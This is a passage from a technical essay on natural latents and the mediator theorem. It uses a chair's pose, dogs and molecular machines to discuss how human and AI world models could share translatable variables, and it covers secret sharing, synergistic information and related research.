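The observer no longer needs to learn B from the parts, because it is available from another source. For sound, a third option is to wait for the vibration to fade. In a wooden frame that loses 2% of its vibrational energy per radian, the amplitude of a 200 Hz vibration falls by a factor of e in about 0.08 seconds (own estimate).

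Conditioning on too much can leave almost nothing for the latent to capture. If the background B includes the exact state of one leg, for example, B already determines the pose. Someone who conditions on the temperature map would then disagree with someone who conditions on the leg about whether the chair's pose is a latent at all. Wentworth and Lorell give no rule for choosing the background. For the chair, temperature and sound seem harmless choices because neither gives appreciable information about the pose.

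### Tiny mixtures

The theorems about natural latents assume that two observers assign the same probabilities to what they will see. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), a post in Wentworth and Lorell's series, shows what can happen when the probabilities differ slightly. The example uses a communication channel that takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. There are two hypotheses:

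- The channel works, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. The whole message is then a natural latent.
- The channel is broken, and X₂ is unrelated to X₁. The natural latent is then empty.

Alice gives the broken channel a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob gives the working channel a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, since that is how much evidence it would take to move one of them to the other's view. For Alice the message is still a natural latent, with an error of about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 2⁻³⁰ bits, and for Bob the empty latent is equally good. A 50-bit difference between their predictions therefore produces a million-bit difference between their latents, with almost no error in either. Longer messages can make the mismatch arbitrarily large, so a small KL divergence between observers' predictions does not guarantee that their natural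 latents are nearly the same.

Commenters on the post question whether this is a defect. One compares it to a short scientific paper that settles a dispute between two theories, after which a reader may reasonably rethink a whole field. Another argues that a sensible mind would keep a separate model for each hypothesis and weigh them against each other, rather than look for one latent over the mixture.

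For the chair, the corresponding hypotheses are that it is in one piece and that it has been taken apart and the pieces scattered. Its legs and backrest share a pose of 58 bits if it is whole and nothing if it is in pieces. Suppose Alice and Bob each give the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Their predictions then differ by about 10 bits and their latents by 58, with errors of about 0.06 bits (own estimates). The problem therefore exists for a chair too, but the difference between the latents is about six times the difference between the predictions, instead of 20,000 times.

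It also disappears once they examine the chair. Suppose Bob begins with odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 that the chair is in pieces, and then sees that the legs and the backrest indicate the same pose to within a millimetre and a degree. Scattered pieces would match this closely by chance with a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁸, so Bob's odds are now about 2⁸, or 256, to 1 that the chair is whole (own calculation). The example is therefore a problem mainly for people who hold firm and opposite opinions about a chair that neither has examined.

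Milder disagreements do not make the latent jump. If Alice expects the chair to flex by 1 mm and Bob expects 1.2 mm, their predictions for one coordinate of the flex differ by about 0.04 bits (own calculation), and both would still use the pose. A bound added to the post in July 2024 covers small differences more generally. If each observer builds a latent by redrawing every part given the others, the divergence between the two redrawn latents is, on average, at most

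$$n\,D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where n is the number of parts, and P and Q are the observers' predictions. The post calls this bound mediocre because of the factor n. With the legs as one part and the rest of the chair as the other, n is only 2, but with thousands of small patches the bound would say very little.

*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) later provided a theorem for checking whether a latent is vulnerable. If a latent stays natural over a mixture of hypotheses however their weights change, it must be natural under each hypothesis separately. The shared pose of a chair fails this test when one of the hypotheses is a heap of pieces. It passes if the observer assumes that the chair is whole, which makes wholeness part of the background information, like temperature and sound.

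## One chair in two different world models

Alice asks a household robot to put a chair by the window, facing out. Her request is about the chair's pose, which is a variable in her world model. The robot's AI may predict the same room using a variable for every atom, or using variables that no human has a word for. The AI can carry out the request only if something in its model corresponds to the pose.

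*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the general form of this difficulty, called the pointers problem. What people want depends on latent variables in their own world models. For example, people cared about friends and trees long before anyone knew about the quantum fields that make up both. An AI that acts on such wishes needs its own version of those variables and has to base its goals on them. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face a similar task. Reducing a network to a simpler circuit with the same behavior is easier than working out which things in the world its internal variables represent.

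The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the idea that two models can make the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell use the mediator theorem to show that the structures cannot differ in every way.

### From the AI's variables to the pose

Both Alice and the AI can observe the surfaces of the chair's front legs, X₁, and of its backrest, X₂. Alice's model explains what these have in common by the pose, and the AI's model explains it by some other set of variables, Λ. The theorem then applies in four steps (the figures are own estimates):

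1. Alice rounds the pose to ten centimetres and ten degrees. If the chair can be anywhere in a cube three metres wide, at any angle, the rounded pose contains about 28.6 bits.
2. The rounded pose is redundant. If each part gives every coordinate with an error of a hundredth of a rounding step (1 mm or 0.1°), either part alone leaves about 0.16 bits of uncertainty, so ε_red = 0.16.
3. The AI's variables mediate. Suppose that for someone who knows Λ, the front legs and the backrest share at most 0.1 bits, so ε_med = 0.1.
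4. The AI's variables therefore nearly determine the pose:

$$H(\text{pose} \mid \Lambda) \le 0.1 + 2 \times 0.16 = 0.42 \text{ bits}$$

When the average uncertainty is h bits, the best guess is wrong at most h/2 of the time. Someone who knew the AI's variables could therefore guess Alice's rounded pose correctly at least 79% of the time.

This only requires Alice's pose to be redundant, not to mediate. For the wooden chair, coarser rounding improved redundancy but weakened mediation, so here Alice can round as coarsely as she likes. The AI's variables are guaranteed to determine the pose, but not the reverse, because they may also include the temperature and the position of every atom.

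Suppose the AI has no variable for pose and instead tracks every atom in a slice of the chair that separates the front legs from the backrest. Atoms push only on their neighbours, so at equilibrium the state of the slice accounts for all the information the legs and backrest share. The theorem therefore implies that the slice determines the pose, and anyone who knows the chair's geometry can indeed fit a pose to the atoms in the slice.

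Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Suppose Alice wants her variable to be a function of whatever mediating variables the AI uses. The AI might use the complete state of the front legs, since a part trivially mediates between itself and anything else, or it might use the complete state of the backrest. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from the front legs alone and from the backrest alone, which is the redundancy condition. A constant meets this condition too, so the theorem also requires Alice's variable to mediate. A scratch on one leg has no such guarantee, because the AI can explain everything that the front legs and the backrest have in common without representing the scratch.

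### What the two models must share

Alice and the AI must make the same predictions about the front legs and the backrest, and both must treat the front legs as one variable and the backrest as another. They can describe each part differently, for example in inches or in millimetres. They may also have learned from different data and may disagree about everything else.

The third assumption is that the AI's variables mediate. In a neural network, a researcher has to find variables that do. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a network that predicts the rolls of a biased die. If the researcher finds internal activations that account for what the first hundred rolls have in common with the next hundred, those activations must encode the die's bias, though they may encode other things too.

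The theorem tolerates small errors in redundancy and mediation, but it requires the two sets of predictions to match exactly. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell admit that they don't know how to handle approximate agreement gracefully and that their first attempt didn't work. In their example of a channel that may be broken, a small difference in predictions produces a huge difference in latents.

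The same post tests the guarantee on a small dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. Wentworth and Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice from different starting points and treated the runs as two agents. Each run assigns every flower to a cluster, and the cluster label is the latent. Mediation holds exactly in both models because the program assumes the measurements are independent within a cluster. Redundancy here is the weak kind, which means the label can be recovered from any three of the four measurements.

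| Quantity, in bits | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy errors, summed over the four measurements | 0.168 | 0.246 |
| Uncertainty about the label given all four measurements | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Upper bound on uncertainty about this run's label, given the other run's | 0.366 | 0.444 |
| Estimated value of that uncertainty | 0.222 | 0.222 |

A label contains about 1.57 bits, so either run's label gives most of the information in the other's. The bounds held even though they don't account for the difference between the two runs' predictions. This test was easy, however, because two runs of one program on the same flowers are much more alike than a person and an AI.

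For the chair, Alice can test redundancy directly in the AI's model, so her predictions need not equal the AI's (own argument). Equal predictions are needed only to carry redundancy over from her model to the AI's. She can write down her two recipes, one for computing the rounded pose from the front legs and one for computing it from the backrest, and apply both to chairs that the AI's model generates. If the results nearly always match, the pose is redundant under the AI's own predictions. The theorem then applies entirely within the AI's model, though the AI's variables still have to mediate.

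### A translation exists, but nobody has to find it

The theorem shows that some function takes the AI's variables to the pose, but it doesn't identify that function. Wentworth and Lorell write that agents "still need to do the hard work" of figuring out which words refer to which latents.

The function could also be impractical to compute. Suppose the AI stored the pose after scrambling it with a one-way function, which is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled value would still determine the pose in the sense of the theorem, because entropy doesn't depend on computing time. Wentworth lists this among the open problems in *The Plan − 2025 Update*. Natural latents constrain what information a mind has to pass around much more than how the mind represents it. They may also identify the variables that belong in a physical law without giving the law itself, so Alice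 could find the pose in the AI's model without learning how the AI expects the chair to move when someone pushes it.

Applying the redrawing method from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* to the AI's predictions would show a researcher what information to look for, but not where the AI stores it.

We have some reason to hope that the AI keeps the chair's pose in a convenient form. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to pass along the smallest variable that still supports its predictions, and that a system that must work despite losing any one input will tend to track the largest variable that every input provides. Both descriptions fit a natural latent. For the chair, such a latent replaces some 10²⁶ atomic positions with about 29 bits. They offer this argument as an intuition, and the paper contains no theorem about what a learning system will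 store.

A variable that can be read from a model may still be the wrong one. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 introduction to natural latents warns that if "good" is a natural concept, so is "seems good but is actually bad", and that anyone searching a model for the first has to separate it from the second. The commenter expects this to be easier for "diamond" than for "human values". A chair is closer to the diamond, because its actual pose differs from the pose shown by a camera only when the camera is faulty or somebody has tampered with it, and an observer can usually tell the two poses apart by using a second camera or touching the chair.

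### Learning a word from the other side of the chair

Children provide another argument that minds share variables like these, because a child can learn a new word from a few examples and sometimes from one. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* calculates how surprising this is. Suppose a child's view of a scene contains a million bits, and a word could stand for any yes-or-no function of those bits. There are

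$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

such functions, so picking one out takes 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with about 301,000 digits. An example labelled "chair" or "not a chair" provides at most one bit. The child must therefore have a short list of possible meanings before hearing the word. With a thousand candidates, ten bits are enough.

Some of the shortening comes from earlier learning. Another commenter on the 2024 introduction points out that a child learning "dog" already knows about animals, heads and legs, and has only a few differences left to notice.

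The child's short list also has to match the parent's. Suppose they sit on opposite sides of a chair and the parent says it has fallen over. The parent judges this from the backrest, and the child has to check it from the front legs. If the phrase stood for something that only the backrest revealed, the child could never learn the phrase from where they sit. Anything each can work out from their own side is redundant over the two parts, so if the pose is a natural latent, it determines whether the chair has "fallen over".

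Conversation isn't always like this. People walk around furniture, and a parent can mention chewing gum under the seat, where the child can't see it. The argument covers only words that people learn and use while looking at different parts of an object.

A chair is still called a chair after somebody moves it, so the word "chair" doesn't refer to pose either. Wentworth and Lorell propose that nouns for rigid objects, such as "teacup", refer to clusters of similar geometries, and that verbs, such as "free fall", refer to clusters of similar trajectories, or sequences of poses.

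Wentworth and Lorell call this a sketch with large gaps. With two teacups on the table, their definition of geometry gives a single variable that combines both shapes. They also don't say which features of a shape to use for clustering. *Interoperable High Level Structures* adds that their two proposals about how minds come to share nouns, one based on probabilities and one on the length of descriptions, are totally different models. Word learning is good evidence that a shared short list exists, but much weaker evidence for any particular account of what is on it.

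The evidence is also about humans, who have nearly the same brains and senses. Two children might share a short list because evolution gave them the same learning method, and an AI with a different method could then have a different list. The argument about AI therefore needs the mediator theorem, which doesn't depend on similar brains.

### Objections and replies

The theorem takes the division into parts as given, and a different division can make the redundancy disappear. Suppose the chair can stand at any of 256 places along a wall, and L and B are the positions of its legs and its backrest. Either position determines the place, so both contain the same 8 bits. The midpoint (L + B)/2 and the distance B − L describe the same chair. The midpoint contains all 8 bits, and the distance contains none because it never changes, so these two variables share no information. Physicists use both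 kinds of description.

Wentworth answers that physics gives a reason to prefer the first kind. He is willing to assume that different minds converge on a shared notion of which things are near each other in space and time, so each part should be the state of the world in one small region. The legs and the backrest are regions, but an observer has to look at two places half a metre apart to calculate the midpoint. This is a reasonable answer for the chair, but it leaves open how large the regions should be. Size was decisive for the gear, because a hundred atoms were far too few to give its speed.

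There is also a threat of circularity. To work out the chair's pose, an observer has to know which particles belong to the chair, but the evidence that they belong together is that they share a pose. A reader of the 2024 introduction raised the same problem for "dog", which seems to require a collection of dogs before anyone can say what dogs have in common. Wentworth replied that two definitions can refer to each other harmlessly, just as two equations can contain the same two unknowns. For a room full of furniture, the equations would be

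$$\text{membership} = f(\text{data}, \text{poses}), \qquad \text{poses} = g(\text{data}, \text{membership})$$

If the second equation is only a rearrangement of the first, the two equations don't determine a solution. Otherwise they usually have only a few solutions, and clustering programs find one by alternating between the equations. The methods that find a protein's stable core work in the same way. There can be more than one solution, as with calmodulin, which has two equally good cores.

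Another worry is that the variables a mind uses depend on what it wants and how it is built. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that concepts like love and humour may be natural for humans but much less so for an AI with a different architecture. A commenter on the 2024 introduction would rather define abstractions by what they allow an agent to do. For example, the spoken word "stop" is useful because other people react to it, which has little to do with how many different sound waves count as the same word.

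Wentworth's main approach, which he calls "territory-first", looks for physical facts that make one summary the right one for any observer. This works well for pose, although related concepts can depend partly on the observer. "Chair" means something to sit on, and "behind the chair" can depend on where the speaker stands. But a mind with no interest in sitting would still need the pose to predict the backrest's position from the front legs, because the stiffness of the wood makes pose the variable that connects them. Its goals would only affect whether it makes that prediction. Nobody has found a comparable physical fact for love or humour.

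Another objection is that neural networks may agree with each other and with people because they learned from human material. Wentworth and Lorell mention, as evidence of shared concepts, that engineers can merge separately trained networks and that networks seem to contain many concepts humans recognise. But these networks learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, and ordinary cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. A network trained only on simulations of quantum physics might form variables with no everyday counterpart. Adding every other kind of data might not produce a single common picture either, because the physical theories that work at different scales don't always fit together smoothly.

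The theorem doesn't rely on that evidence, and the case for pose doesn't depend on photographs, since radar, sonar and touch would all give the same position for the chair. But the objection is right about scale. If all of a mind's observations came from a cubic micrometre of one leg, it would have no second part to predict and no use for the pose. Pose is a natural variable for minds that observe chairs at roughly the scale of a chair. The theorem is already restricted to such minds, because it assumes that both minds make predictions about the same two parts.

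The harshest criticism is that the technical results are oversold. Wentworth's 2022 theorem about redrawn patches requires infinitely many variables, but the world contains only finitely many windows or pieces of chair. The infinite case isn't a reliable guide even to large finite ones, because the information two variables share in the limit can differ from the limit of the information they share in larger and larger systems. Wentworth has since agreed that finite approximations are the right approach, and conceded that he was overexcited when he said it was basically proven that a small summary can hold everything relevant far away.

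The mediator theorem does not have this fault. It applies to two parts of one finite chair, its errors are explicit, and its proof takes a few lines of algebra. The criticism still applies to the wider claim that the world is full of natural latents and that they match human concepts, which no theorem establishes. Wentworth and Lorell had to withdraw some later results, which is a good reason to check new ones carefully.

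### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation leads to a similar conclusion about agreement between minds, but it is based on efficient description instead of redundancy and mediation. It allows many latents at once, each attached to a particular group of observed parts.

Suppose a room contains two chairs, each in one of 32 equally likely poses. The room's temperature takes one of 100 equally likely values. An observer sees two parts of each chair and can measure the temperature of every part. No single natural latent covers all four parts, because only the temperature can be worked out from each part, and it doesn't explain why the two parts of one chair indicate the same pose.

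A good condensation attaches the temperature to all four parts, each pose to the two parts of its own chair, and the jitter of each part to that part alone. The theory scores such a model as follows:

1. Choose any set of parts.
2. Add up the bits in every latent attached to at least one part in the set, counting for each latent only what remains uncertain once the latents attached to larger groups containing its own are known.
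3. Compare the total with the entropy of the chosen parts. The total can't be smaller, and a good model keeps it close for every set.

Apart from jitter, one part of the first chair contains 6.6 bits of temperature and 5 bits of pose, and the model above uses exactly 11.6 bits to encode it. A model that put the temperature and both poses into one large latent would use 16.6 bits for the same part, because it would also encode the second chair's pose (own calculation). It would encode all four parts together efficiently, but not each part alone.

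If two minds assign the same probabilities to what they observe and both have perfect scores, their latents correspond, though more loosely than natural latents do. For each group of parts, one mind's latents for that group and all larger groups containing it together determine the other mind's latents for the same groups. So the first chair's pose and the temperature together translate into their counterparts, but the pose alone might not. For example, one mind could number the 32 poses in an order that depends on the temperature, and the other mind would need the temperature to decode the number. When the scores are slightly imperfect, a weaker version of the result allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring latents.

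Any natural latent over a set of parts yields a condensation of those parts with at most twice the error. Conversely, a good condensation yields a natural latent over any group of parts that has no smaller groups with something extra in common. So condensation is the more general theory, and it handles a room with several objects, which the teacup sketch did not. It shares the mediator theorem's main assumptions, that both minds have the same probabilities and the same division into parts.

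### Evidence that observers represent pose

All these results concern what a mind's variables determine. Experiments are needed to find out whether people or AI systems represent pose in a usable form.

In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes and asked whether each pair showed the same object, regardless of orientation, or two mirror-image objects. For matching pairs, people took about one second to decide when the orientations were the same, and the time rose linearly to more than four seconds for a difference of 180°, a rate of roughly 50° per second. People took no longer when the object was rotated in depth, which changes the drawing a great deal, than when the drawing was rotated in the plane of the page.

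The straight line suggests that people keep the shape fixed in their minds and change its orientation gradually, which requires treating geometry and orientation as separate variables. Lynn Cooper found further support in 1976 when she asked people to imagine a shape turning and showed them a test shape partway through. They responded fastest when the test shape appeared at the angle the imagined one should have reached.

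Pigeons may manage without mental rotation. In 1982, Valerie Hollard and Juan Delius trained pigeons to tell flat shapes from their mirror images. The pigeons' response times hardly depended on the angle, whereas people's did. This shows that the slow turning is a feature of human minds, not a requirement of the task. Pigeons may still represent orientation, since a bird might read off the angle and correct for it in one step. These experiments support the idea that people represent orientation, but they don't test redundancy directly, because none of them showed different parts of one object to different observers.

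Learned simulators, neural networks that predict how objects will move, come closer to the case of the AI and the chair. In 2026, Dou, Guo and colleagues, in *RigidFormer*, described a network that predicts collisions between objects, each of which it receives as a cloud of points. For every time step the program does the following:

1. It selects four well-separated points on each object, called anchors.
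2. The network predicts the acceleration of each anchor, and the program calculates where the anchors would go.
3. The program fits a rotation and a translation to the four predicted positions with the Kabsch algorithm, the least-squares method used for the copper cube.
4. It moves all the object's points by that rotation and translation.

On a standard set of simulated scenes with complex shapes, the typical error after 100 frames was 0.161 m in position and 15.3° in orientation. The best earlier method had errors of 0.176 m and 17.9°, and was about 100 times slower.

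The program represents pose because Dou and colleagues designed it to. Its third step "enforces rigidity by construction", forcing every object to move rigidly. The program also receives labels that assign each point to an object, so it avoids the circular problem of inferring membership and pose from each other. Its success supports the argument about limited bandwidth by showing that pose is an efficient variable for predicting collisions, but it doesn't show that a network would discover pose without help.

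Some of their tests bear on redundancy. With anchors chosen at random in both training and testing, the position error after 100 frames was 0.163 m, almost the same as before, so it hardly matters which four points represent an object. Three anchors gave a larger error of 0.198 m, although three exact points are enough to fix a pose, presumably because a fourth helps average out prediction errors. Eight anchors gave 0.208 m, so adding more points didn't keep reducing the error. The network also made stable predictions when the researchers hid a quarter of each object's points, but they report that prediction becomes difficult when the visible points capture too little of the shape.

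A stronger test would train a network with no built-in assumption of rigidity and no object labels on video of moving furniture. Researchers could then look for internal variables that account for what the front legs and the backrest have in common, and check whether the pose can be read from them. They could repeat this with other kinds of networks and data. Wentworth calls this the "mind-first" approach to natural abstractions, and describes it as much more wide open than the work on physical systems.

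## A dog and a molecular machine

Anyone who knows a chair's geometry can work out its pose from almost any piece of it. Thane Ruthenis, who is developing his own theory of abstraction, pointed out in a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 introduction to natural latents that many familiar things don't work this way. One of his examples is a dog, because a carbon atom in a particular place could also belong to a cat or an elephant, and numbering all the atoms wouldn't help. The other is a molecular machine designed atom by atom. One of its arms can be in the same position whether the machine is gathering material or travelling, so nobody can tell from that arm what the machine is doing.

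Ruthenis allows one small exception. If every animal stands in a box of the same size, flesh near the edge of the box makes an elephant a little more likely than a dog.

### Information that only a group provides

*Synergistic information* about a variable is information that a group of parts contains together but no smaller subset of the group contains. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) illustrates it with two independent random bits, X and Y, and their exclusive or (XOR), T = X ⊕ Y, which is 0 if X and Y are equal and 1 if they differ.

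| X | Y | T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing only X leaves both values of T equally likely, and so does knowing only Y. X and Y together determine T, so the whole bit is synergistic. Ruthenis's machine might work like this, travelling when two of its arms point the same way and gathering when they point in opposite directions.

T is a very poor natural latent over X and Y. Either bit alone leaves a full bit of uncertainty about T, so the redundancy error is 1 bit. X and Y are independent, but given T, each determines the other, so the mediation error is also 1 bit. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (Ruthenis, 2025) makes the general point that learning a synergistic variable creates dependence between the parts, whereas learning a redundant one removes it.

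Real cases are usually mixtures. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, describe a way of separating the information that two parts give about T into redundant information R, unique information U₁ and U₂, and synergistic information S:

$$I(X_1;T) = R + U_1, \quad I(X_2;T) = R + U_2, \quad I(X_1,X_2;T) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

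There are four unknowns and only three equations, so they don't determine the synergy uniquely. For example, adenylate kinase, a molecular machine, transfers a phosphate group only when its LID and NMP domains are both closed. If each were closed half the time, independently of the other, then seeing one domain would give 0.31 bits about whether the enzyme is ready, and seeing both would give 0.81 bits. The synergy could then be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.50 bits, depending on how much of the information counts as redundant (own calculation). With three parts, there are 18 unknowns and 7 equations.

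Researchers have proposed many measures to fill the gap but haven't agreed on one. Matthias and colleagues prove that no measure can keep three familiar properties of information at once: being nonnegative, obeying a chain rule, and staying the same when the values are relabeled. The choice hardly matters in the XOR example, because the first two equations force R, U₁ and U₂ to be zero if no term is negative.

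Pose is also partly synergistic when the parts are single atoms. One atom's position gives no information about a chair's orientation, at least when the chair is away from the walls. Two well-separated atoms give 15.3 of the 23.8 bits needed to specify the orientation to the nearest degree (own estimate), and three atoms that are not in a line determine it.

Synergy therefore doesn't distinguish the chair from the dog. The chair is special because almost any three of its 10²⁶ atoms are enough to determine its pose, if they are well spread out.

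### How much of a dog is enough

Wentworth and Lorell treat an individual dog as redundant over features such as its face, fur, genome and bark, any one of which usually identifies it. But these features are large or special parts of the animal, and a small part chosen at random may not identify it.

DNA is the smallest of them. Biologists can identify most animal species from a standard stretch of about 650 base pairs, which contains about 40,000 atoms. A cube of tissue with as many atoms is about 7 nm wide. It usually contains water and a few proteins, and looks much the same in a dog as in a cat (own estimates).

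Ruthenis argues that a compact sample containing DNA needs far fewer atoms than a sample scattered across the body. He compares this to finding out what a book is about. A few consecutive sentences are usually enough, while the same number of letters picked from random pages would show little more than how common each letter is.

The comparison works for the book, but less well for the dog. If a dog has a volume of 20 litres, 20,000 atoms scattered at random through it are about a centimetre apart. An observer who knows their positions can see the dog's outline, including the legs and muzzle. The stretch of DNA has about twice as many atoms (own estimate).

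For the molecular machine, the sampled atoms may have to come from different arms. Three atoms from three different arms might be enough to determine what it is doing, while a million atoms from one arm might not. In a robot with a memory chip, a compact sample of the chip could identify the model, but a sample of a limb probably couldn't. No single percentage of atoms or method of choosing them suits all of these cases.

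### Samples of two per cent

Wentworth agreed with much of the objection. Strong redundancy, in which any one part is enough, is too strict for everyday concepts, because nobody recognises a dog from one atom. But a dog can lose far more than one atom and still be recognisable, so weak redundancy, which allows for the loss of only one part, is too weak a requirement.

He suggested an intermediate condition, that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. He hoped that the probability distribution of the atoms given "dog" would then split up in some simple way, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does. A dog easily meets the condition, since 20,000 atoms are only about 10⁻²³ of the total.

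The simple version of the idea fails, as Wentworth himself noted, because someone can use XOR to hide a message among the parts. For many bits, XOR gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. To hide a one-bit message among 1,000 parts:

1. List every possible group of 20 parts, which is 2% of the total.
2. For each group, give 19 of its members a new random bit.
3. Give the remaining member whichever bit makes the XOR of all 20 equal to the message.

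Anyone who holds 20 parts can look up the bits for their group and recover the message. Anyone who holds 19 learns nothing, because every group has at least one bit missing, and that bit could be either 0 or 1. The message can thus be recovered from any 2% of the parts, but knowing it doesn't make the parts independent, because someone who also holds 19 members of a group can work out the bit that the twentieth stores for that group.

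This construction needs enormous parts, because each one belongs to about 7 × 10³⁹ groups and must store one bit for each group (own calculation). Wentworth saw a possible solution, since a reasonable limit on the size of the parts would exclude constructions like this.

Unfortunately, cryptographers know much smaller constructions. Adi Shamir published one in 1979 for the problem they call secret sharing, and *Threshold Secret Sharing Requires a Linear-Size Alphabet* (Bogdanov, Guo and Komargodski, 2020) summarises it. To let any t parts reveal a secret, a dealer chooses a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose constant term is the secret, and gives part number i the polynomial's value at i. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime larger than the number of parts.

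With t = 2 the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 7, the random slope is 4 and the prime is 11, the first three parts are 0, 4 and 8. Anyone who holds the first two can work out that the slope is 4 and subtract it from 0 to get −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Someone who holds only the first part learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a slope that makes the first part 0.

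For 1,000 parts and a threshold of 20, the prime can be 1,009, so each part needs about 10 bits instead of 10⁴⁰. Shamir's method is close to the best possible. For n parts and a threshold of t, Bogdanov and colleagues quote a lower bound of log₂(n − t + 2) bits per part, which is 9.9 bits here. They also prove another bound for thresholds close to n.

A limit below 9.9 bits would exclude this exact scheme, but approximate schemes can use even fewer bits per part. *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares* (Lin, Cheraghchi and colleagues, 2018) describes schemes that need only one bit per part, given enough parts, if a negligible chance of error and a negligible leak of information are allowed. For any two fractions, such as 1% and 2%, there is a scheme in which every sample of the smaller size reveals essentially nothing and every sample of the larger size almost certainly reveals the whole message.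 With those fractions, the message can have nearly 1% as many bits as there are parts.

A sensible limit on the size of the parts could hardly be lower than one bit, so such a limit can't fix Wentworth's condition by itself. In these constructions, half of a sufficient sample can be useless, whereas half of the 20,000 scattered atoms would still show roughly the shape of a dog. An added assumption, that smaller samples remain partly informative, might fix the condition (own suggestion).

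The later results on natural latents don't settle the matter. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper still requires each part alone to determine the latent. In August 2026 they returned to the claim in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which concerns whether a latent that is uncertain given all the parts can be replaced by one that isn't. The trade-off in *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* applies to two views of the same thing and doesn't cover random samples of many parts.

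### Levels of parts

Ruthenis suggested working in levels. An observer could find the state of one arm of the machine from a modest sample of its atoms, then the state of the machine from the states of several arms. There need not be any simple relation between the atoms and the state of the whole machine. In an animal, the levels might run from atoms to molecules, tissues, organs and the dog. Each level would supply the units for the next and determine which units count as neighbours and how large a sample should be.

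He added at once that this "doesn't exactly work either". His 2025 essay develops it into a procedure:

1. For every set of parts, find the variable that gives the most information about the set as a whole and none about any smaller selection from it.
2. Treat these synergistic variables as additional parts.
3. Look for information that several members of the enlarged collection have in common.
4. Remove that information from the lower levels, so that it appears only once.

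The procedure can handle Shamir's scheme. Each group with exactly enough parts to reveal the secret has a synergistic variable that contains the secret, because any smaller selection from that group gives no information about it. The secret is therefore redundant over these variables. Similarly, a strand of DNA and the shape of a skull are each synergistic over their atoms, and "dog" is redundant over such features.

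This holds only for an observer who already knows the object is an ordinary animal. A statue can have a dog's head, and an engineered creature might have a dog's DNA in only some of its organs. Ruthenis therefore suggests that "dog" is synergistic over the features for someone who knows nothing about the object, and becomes redundant once that person learns it is an ordinary animal.

Ruthenis grants several difficulties. Including the synergistic variables counts some information twice. For example, two random bits contain 2 bits in total, but a description that also includes their XOR has 3. The number of sets doubles with every added part, so a machine with 30 arms has about a billion, and listing every set of atoms in a dog is infeasible. There is still no agreed measure of redundant information among many variables. The procedure also needs a suitable list of parts to start from, which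 he calls a deceptively major problem.

Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of efficient descriptions, also has trouble with XOR. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains that in a perfect condensation, any single example determines every latent above it. This is impossible for two random bits and their XOR. Separate latents for the three variables use 3 bits in total where 2 would do, and a single large latent uses 2 bits for each variable where 1 would do (own calculation).

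A reader of Ruthenis's essay suggests a simpler approach: choose a collection of groups of parts, and require each group to determine the latent. For strong redundancy, the groups are all the single parts, and for weak redundancy, they are all the groups that leave out exactly one part. For a dog, the collection would contain every group of atoms from which an observer can recognise it. This describes the dog well, but it is too permissive in general, because one could choose groups to suit almost any variable.

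### Living things and their rigid parts

The mediator theorem needs only two groups that don't overlap. A dog's head and hindquarters qualify, for observers who know they are looking at an ordinary animal. If an AI's variables account for everything those two parts have in common, the variables must nearly determine whether the animal is a dog. The argument about translation between minds therefore extends to dogs, but it depends on which parts the two minds observe. Almost any two patches of a chair would work, but a patch of short brown fur could belong to a dog or a cow.

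The machine may not have two such groups. If its state depends on the XOR of all its arms, an observer needs to see every arm to determine it, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a mind that sees the machine at only one moment. But if the machine stays in one state for an hour, an observer could determine that state from the whole machine at noon and again at half past twelve. The state is then redundant over time, like the geometry of a chair. Ruthenis considers this approach but finds it unambitious because it doesn't explain how the state relates to the arms.

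The general concept "dog" needs yet another choice of parts. One dog may have three legs, so nobody can learn from a single animal that dogs usually have four. Wentworth and Lorell take random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the parts, and the general properties of dogs as the latent. People evidently use this latent without knowing its full value, which includes a typical dog genome of about 1.2 gigabytes. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an open question why that is useful.

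The argument about chairs applies most directly to an animal's bones. A dog has about 320 of them, and each is stiff enough that an observer who knows its shape can work out its pose from almost any patch of it. To tell whether the dog is sitting or standing, the observer has to combine the poses of several bones. So the rigid-body example is better evidence that different minds would share the concept of a thigh bone than the concept of a dog.
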